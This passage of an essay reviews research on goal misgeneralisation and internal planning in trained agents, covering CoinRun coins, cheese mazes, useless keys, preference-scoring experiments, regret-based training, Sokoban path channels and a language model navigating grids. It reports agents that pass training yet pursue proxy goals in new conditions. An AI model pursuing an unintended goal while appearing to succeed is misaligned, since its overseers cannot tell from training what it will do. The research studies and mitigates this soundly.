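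Nayebi's argument applies well to the hidden target. Suppose a controller has to report whether the target behind the cloud is now north or south of a certain line. What it saw earlier makes north 90% likely on one flight and south 90% likely on another. When it reports, all the current measurements, including the vehicle's heading, are the same on both flights. A controller without memory must answer "north" with the same probability on both flights, so on average it is right half the time. A controller that remembers can be right 90% of the time, so the one without memory falls 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%, short of the best possible result. Any controller that does better than that must have kept some information from before the target disappeared.

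### What follows for a controller with only heuristics

The theorems in *General agents contain world models* show that if a controller can reach a wide range of distant goals, its heuristics together contain enough information to reconstruct the environment. Saying that such a controller has "only heuristics" is therefore wrong if it means, as it often does, that the controller knows nothing about how the world works. The controller may still operate only by heuristics. An enormous table with an entry for every goal and situation would contain the same information and never predict anything. The paper explicitly proves only that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

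The theorems don't cover the interceptor because it has a single short task. Its success against a visible target isn't evidence of a model either, since a reactive rule such as proportional navigation would do as well. Evidence of a model would have to come from flights that a reactive rule couldn't manage, such as recovering its course after a gust while the target is hidden.

The theorems are more useful in reverse. If a controller lacks some information about its environment, there must be goals or changes for which that information matters, and the controller will do badly on some of them. This is a reason to expect a controller with a few rules of thumb to fail somewhere, even if it hasn't failed yet. The theorems don't show under what conditions it will fail, or whether those conditions will arise in practice. Good performance on a set of tests also doesn't show that the controller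 has information the tests didn't require. As Nayebi observes, no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its tasks depends on the difference.

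## What trained agents do outside their training conditions

A controller with only a few rules of thumb will probably fail somewhere. In strange conditions, the interceptor might wander, or it might fly expertly at the wrong vehicle. Abram Demski, who drew the distinction between selection and control, tentatively predicts that a learned controller that runs no internal search will behave less coherently in novel conditions than one that does. Behavior is coherent in this sense if some objective explains it well, even one the trainers didn't intend, so his prediction favors wandering.

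A system that searches should still act on its objective in an unfamiliar place, but heuristics have no shared objective to coordinate them. "Target to the left, bank left" and "ground close, climb" may work together on every training flight and then conflict over a hillside. Demski has low confidence in this prediction. He thinks a controller like a guided missile, with a simple model of the world and an objective marked in it, might stay coherent without searching. Such a controller could also consistently pursue the wrong goal.

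### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiments on this question come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. When they changed the picture's contrast, a trained agent could no longer play. This was a failure of capability rather than goal misgeneralisation, which requires the agent to keep its skills.

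To produce goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained agents on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The game constantly generated new levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorizing a route. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin, even though only the coin had ever earned them points.

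"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe this behavior, but further tests favored "move right". The tests also showed that the actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions, had learned a direction, while the critic, the part that estimates future reward, had learned a location. This weakens Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that a sharp fall in a controller's estimate of future reward could reveal what it is aiming at, because in CoinRun the estimate would point to something other than what guides the character's movement.

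Results in mazes were similar. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They went to the gem 89% of the time, so color had mattered more than shape.

In the keys-and-chests game, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though half the keys were useless and collecting them only delayed the reward.

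This result counts against Demski's prediction. The agents were feedforward networks with no memory between steps and no built-in planner, yet they went from key to key through mazes they had never seen, and "collect keys" explains what they did. If they worked by heuristics, heuristics were enough for coherent behavior, possibly because they shared a cue. If training has taught a network many ways of approaching a key, all of them will lead to keys in a new maze too, without any internal objective to coordinate them.

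Langosco and colleagues also say what "coherent" means more exactly, using the method of Orseau and colleagues for telling agents from devices. They compare two explanations of a path τ:

p(agent) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p(device) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The first sum is over possible goals R, and the second is over possible fixed policies d. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new conditions and the first sum is, on average, larger than the second.

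Suppose an agent passes five junctions and takes the turn towards a key each time. A device that is equally likely to make any sequence of turns would produce this one with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. Suppose also that reaching keys is one of four equally likely goals, and that an agent with that goal would turn towards the key 90% of the time. The goal explanation then gives the sequence a probability of at least 0.25 × 0.9⁵, or about 15%, which is higher than the device explanation gives. But the result depends on the list of goals. With a hundred equally likely goals, that minimum drops to 0.6%, and the device explanation might give the higher probability.

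But the keys experiment isn't a clean test of the prediction. Nobody checked whether these networks did something like search within a single step. Demski's claim also compares general tendencies, so one coherent controller doesn't refute it. Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce goal misgeneralisation, so their results don't show how often controllers behave incoherently instead.

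Their results do establish that good training performance doesn't determine which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals call for the same behavior throughout training but not elsewhere. Correcting the reward doesn't remove the ambiguity. If engineers train an agent on labels that are always right, it may learn to give the right label or to give the label an engineer would give, and the two differ only on inputs that would fool the engineer.

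### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

A better test of coherence is to give many agents many choices and check whether each agent's choices are consistent with each other. Brown and Young (2026) ran such a test in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each maze was an 8 × 8 grid with walls on about a fifth of its squares. The agent saw the maze as a picture and moved one square at a time. It received 1 point for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach one. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps.

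The goal objects came in three colors (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 more agents. For some later analyses, they added agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, which brought the total to 298.

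For the test, Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent on every pair for 100 episodes and recorded which object it reached first, if any. Training gave the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between, say, a green ring and a black plus.

To see whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score of the kind used to rank chess players. If two objects have scores V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A over B is

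1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

If two objects' scores differ by 200 points, the agent should choose the higher-scoring one about 76% of the time, and if they differ by 400 points, about 91%. So an agent that chooses A over B 76% of the time, and B over C equally often, fits the scores only if it chooses A over C about 91% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

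For each agent, Brown and Young fitted scores to its choices in three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in the rest. They left out near ties. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged over all 298 agents, including those that trained with a worthless object present.

These agents were ordinary feedforward networks with three layers for processing the image. If they don't search, this is much broader evidence against Demski's prediction than the keys experiment, since it covers hundreds of agents and doesn't depend on anyone finding a good name for what they pursue. But the novelty was fairly mild, because only the objects were new, while the mazes were of the familiar kind and the controls still worked. Most agents also left most objects alone, so some of their response to the unfamiliar objects was to do nothing.

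Consistent choices don't require a complex mechanism either. A steel ball released midway between two magnets rolls to the stronger one, so ranking the magnets by strength perfectly predicts where it will go. If each object attracts the network to some degree, and the network moves toward the one that attracts it most, it will pass this test without comparing anything against a goal. The result therefore supports the claim that controllers can be coherent, but makes coherence look less impressive.

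### What the agents had learned to approach

Brown and Young also averaged the scores over all objects with a given color or shape to see which features mattered. Shape usually mattered more than color. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things. But an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds, because the cross was the most salient shape. Black was the least salient feature, which makes sense because the walls were also black.

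Networks of this kind do not always follow shape. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line went for the yellow gem. Which feature a network follows seems to depend on the colors and shapes involved and on what else is in the picture, so an engineer would have to measure it for each system.

Agents kept some preferences from earlier training. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded during the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier preference grew stronger and limited what the agent learned about the new feature. An agent that already went to red things of another shape and then trained on a red cross came to value red even more, but it learned to value crosses much less than an agent that trained on the red cross from the start.

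Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. An animal that has learned that a light means food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Likewise, an agent that goes to anything red will reach the red cross without using its shape.

Brown and Young turned this idea into a way of predicting preferences from training history, which they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent by just ten adjustable numbers, one for each color and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. The value of an object is

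v = φ · Sw

where φ marks which color and shape the object has, w is the list of ten numbers, and S is a table that records how salient each feature is and how far learning about one feature spills over to another. The model puts the probability that the agent reaches an object on its own, rather than nothing, at eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). To predict the effect of training, the method adjusts w step by step in the direction that makes reaching the goal more likely. A further term, with weight τ, stops the value from growing for ever and holds it at 1/τ. The best-fitting τ was about 0.7, which gives a final value of about 1.4 and a success rate of about 80%.

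A simplified case shows how this produces the effects of order. Suppose that all features are equally salient and don't spill over, that their values all start at 0, and that training raises the values of the goal's two features equally until they add up to 1.4.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
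| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Red and the cross shape share the remaining 0.7 equally. The cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage, red gains value, and the diamond keeps the value it had. If the two goals shared no feature, the order would make no difference, and Brown and Young found no strong effects of order in such cases.

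The full method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It identified an agent's preferred object 87.7% of the time, or 79.0% in a stricter comparison that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object. These figures come from the same agents that Brown and Young used to fit the method, so they aren't directly comparable with the 89.73%. But the method did almost as well, by its main measure of error, on held-out training histories. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also made useful predictions about agents with two.

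A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.3% right, compared with 87.7% for the full version, so the earlier stage matters. A version given both stages but not their order got 87.1%. Order has a real effect, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

Brown and Young used only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their method also can't show whether the agents are trying to reach anything. It belongs to the same family as models of Pavlovian conditioning, which describe a dog salivating at a bell as well as they describe purposeful behavior. An agent that planned a route to its preferred object and one that was drawn to it without planning could have the same ten numbers.

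### Preventing the wrong goal

If the features that go with reward determine what an agent approaches, trainers should be able to change its goal by changing which features go with reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the levels could find coins anywhere. Agents trained to find cheese in a maze needed more variation. They kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until it had appeared over quite a large region of the maze.

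Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in all but 1% of mazes, and an agent can earn between 0 and 1 in each. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it passes if training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average. They prove that whenever revealing levels are this rare, some policy passes in training and then follows the wrong goal perfectly after release. The proof shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which policy is easier to learn.

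Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against the worst case instead of the average. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible reward there and the reward the policy gets. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and trains the agent on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it isn't, so the adversary will keep choosing levels where the cheese is somewhere else. They prove that a policy whose greatest regret is within some margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

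This guarantee holds for ideal training. To test regret-based training in practice, the researchers compared it with ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels in three games. Ordinary training failed in the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests games until about 10% of levels were revealing. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. All the regret methods succeeded at 1% in the cheese-in-the-corner game. The best one, which could edit levels and knew the highest possible reward in each, succeeded in every game even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing.

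That method used information that trainers rarely have. When the same level-editing adversary had to estimate the highest possible reward from the agent's own best attempt, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. Agents seldom did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low, and the adversary underestimated how much reward they were missing. All the methods also need a source of levels that reveal the wrong goal, and a correct reward in those levels. If no level separates the cheese from the corner and the adversary can't create one, the methods can't use regret to correct an agent that goes to the corner.

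The drone that Gavin and colleagues trained in the large arena would have been a good candidate for training against an adversary rewarded for the drone's regret. That regret was high with hovering targets, which a simple hand-written rule always caught, so an adversary that could make targets hover would have done so often.

These experiments matter for Demski's prediction because only the mix of training situations changed, while the reward function, type of network and task stayed the same. Changing the mix changed whether the agents went for keys or chests, or for the corner or the cheese. Knowing that the networks contained no explicit planner would not have been enough to predict which they went for.

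### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Demski's prediction is about what is inside the network, which the experiments so far have not examined. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where Bush and colleagues found planning in a network trained without a model of its environment. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and worked out much of how it plans.

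The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Unlike the interceptor, it carries its internal state over from one move to the next. That state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these, which they call path channels, work like a map of future moves. In a channel for "push right", for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will later go right.

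A plan develops in roughly this way:

1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes and next to the target squares.
2. Small patterns of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase the last few steps, so that another route can take over.
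4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the slightly higher numbers soon wins.

The evidence for this account is causal as well as correlational. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't alone explain the difference. By altering the numbers in the channels for box and agent movements, they made the network take a different move of their choice 88.1% of the time. When they removed the connections through which two routes suppress each other, both routes stayed active.

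Taufeeque and colleagues also got the network, which had trained on boards of 10 × 10 squares, to solve a 40 × 40 board. Its longer paths tended to fade before they were complete, so the researchers made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

This network grows fragments of a plan from both ends at once, whereas a textbook search would generate complete plans, or at least sequences of moves, score each one and choose the best. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the network has no separate score for the length of a plan. It usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter one joins up first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make it take the longer one.

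They regard the network as the first clear example of an agent that has learned to optimize for a goal by internal reasoning. This is reasonable if competing routes count as candidates and the numbers in the path channels count as scores. It is less clear whether the network meets the strict definition, which requires an explicit objective, because its preference for short routes depends on how fast paths grow and isn't part of anything it uses to score them. The result shows that the division between search and heuristics is too simple, since each step in the list above looks like a heuristic, but together the steps carry out much of a search.

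### Does training favor search?

According to a well-known argument, training should produce networks that search. A difficult task may need a complicated policy, and a search procedure with a simple objective is a very short description of such a policy. If training tends to produce simple solutions, it should therefore tend to produce search.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, replies that this confuses two kinds of simplicity. Programmers like short programs because they save time writing them, but a short program can be very slow to run. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it repeatedly until it happens to be in order. When engineers train a network, they fix the amount of computation and memory in advance, so evaluating many candidate actions uses up resources that a bundle of heuristics could use to choose better actions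 directly. The essay concludes that trained networks will usually be more like thermostats than like chess programs.

The Sokoban network falls under an exception in the essay, so it isn't a counterexample. The exception covers tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. These tasks have no shortcuts, so search is efficient compared with the alternatives. Sokoban qualifies because each puzzle has a new layout and one wrong push can make it unsolvable. The interceptor's task is at the other extreme, since a simple steering rule is usually enough while the target is in view.

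John Wentworth, another writer on AI safety, objects to the essay's definition of search. He defines a search process as anything that takes a problem from some broad class and returns a good solution, and he says the better ones rarely list possible actions and check their consequences. People, he says, spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies. The essay's author agrees that people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, but calls this "not very search-like". By the author's definition, the Sokoban network searches only a little, because it compares few complete alternatives. The network is also a doubtful case under Wentworth's definition, because it solves only one kind of problem.

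The two sides therefore disagree less about what is in trained networks than about what to call it. The essay also suggests that, at a given level of ability, systems that search are more brittle and more likely to go catastrophically wrong in new conditions. This is compatible with Demski's prediction, though it may sound like the opposite, because a system that coherently works towards the wrong thing can do more damage than one that stops behaving coherently.

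This makes the evidence from mazes harder to interpret. According to the essay, search should appear in mazes, so the agents that collected keys may have done more than react to cues. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to train matched groups of networks on the same task, inspect them to see which form plans, and then compare how well a single set of scores predicts each group's choices among unfamiliar objects. Taufeeque and colleagues' method would work for the second step and Brown and Young's for the third. There is good evidence that controllers can be coherent without an explicit planner, but until someone runs this test, it remains open whether they are less coherent than systems that search.

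### A language model on a grid

Language models allow a different kind of test because they receive their goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. They asked it to move to a goal square on a grid and gave it the full grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open space to mazes.

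The model made more mistakes on bigger grids and on grids with more walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. These results fit an agent that pursues the goal square.

Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

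Langosco and colleagues' agents also collected useless keys, but they had earned rewards with keys in the same game. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the language model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. If so, an observer who knew only the instructions, or only how the model behaved on grids without keys, would not have expected the detours.

To see whether the model represents the grid internally, they also trained a small separate network, called a probe, to identify what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at finding walls. A simpler probe was right only 39.1% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, so the information is there but not in an easily readable form.

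If the model acts on this blurred map, some of its mistakes might be sensible moves on that map. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. But a move that is wrong on one map will often be right on another by chance, so a fair test would compare this figure with the figure for an unrelated map. Overall, the decoded map explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real grid did. The fit improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and goal, but having more candidates also makes it easier for any given move to suit one of them.

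The probes could also recover something like a plan. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, a probe predicted all of its next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. After the reasoning, a probe was better at predicting the next move but worse at predicting long sequences. The map also became harder to decode, as if a decision about the next step had replaced a rough picture of the whole grid.

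Unlike Taufeeque and colleagues, they could not show that these representations drive the behavior. They replaced the activity in single layers, at the points where the probes had read the map, with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, but the model's choices didn't change. Replacing the activity in all the layers at once did change its choices, but only at the description of the grid or just before the answer. The overtrained rats posed the same problem, since a representation of the goal can be present without controlling what the animal does.

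### Which facts help to predict behavior

Suppose someone has to bet on what an agent will do in a maze with a black cross and a red ring. If she learns that the agent trained on a red cross and truly pursues its goal, she can infer that it will probably avoid the walls and get somewhere. This is useful, since the CoinRun agent with the altered picture got nowhere, but she still can't tell which object to bet on. If she learns instead that shape mattered more than color in this agent's training, she should bet on the cross, whether the agent pursues it or is merely drawn to it.

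The most useful facts in these experiments were about features. Brown and Young could predict most of the agents' choices among unfamiliar objects from the color and shape of the training goals, a measure of how salient each was, and the order of the training stages. In the regret experiments, the important factor was how often the intended goal was separated from what usually accompanied it. Engineers can learn both kinds of fact before they release a system, without a theory of trying.

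Facts about features help only with differences that someone has thought of. No one could use Brown and Young's ten numbers to predict what an agent would do if its controls were reversed or its maze were five times as large. Knowing the mechanism is more useful for changes like these. Taufeeque and colleagues could make the Sokoban network take a longer route and solve a much larger board because they knew how it extends its paths. They could not have worked out how to do either from knowing only that the network plans.

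Such knowledge is hard to get and still rare, and partial knowledge can mislead. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that an agent's own model of the world can help predict its decisions in new conditions, where past behavior alone may not. But the results behind this claim take the agent's goal as given, and the coin and key experiments left the goal in doubt. An engineer who found an accurate model of the world inside the interceptor would still need to know whether the interceptor steers by the target's shape or by its orange paint.
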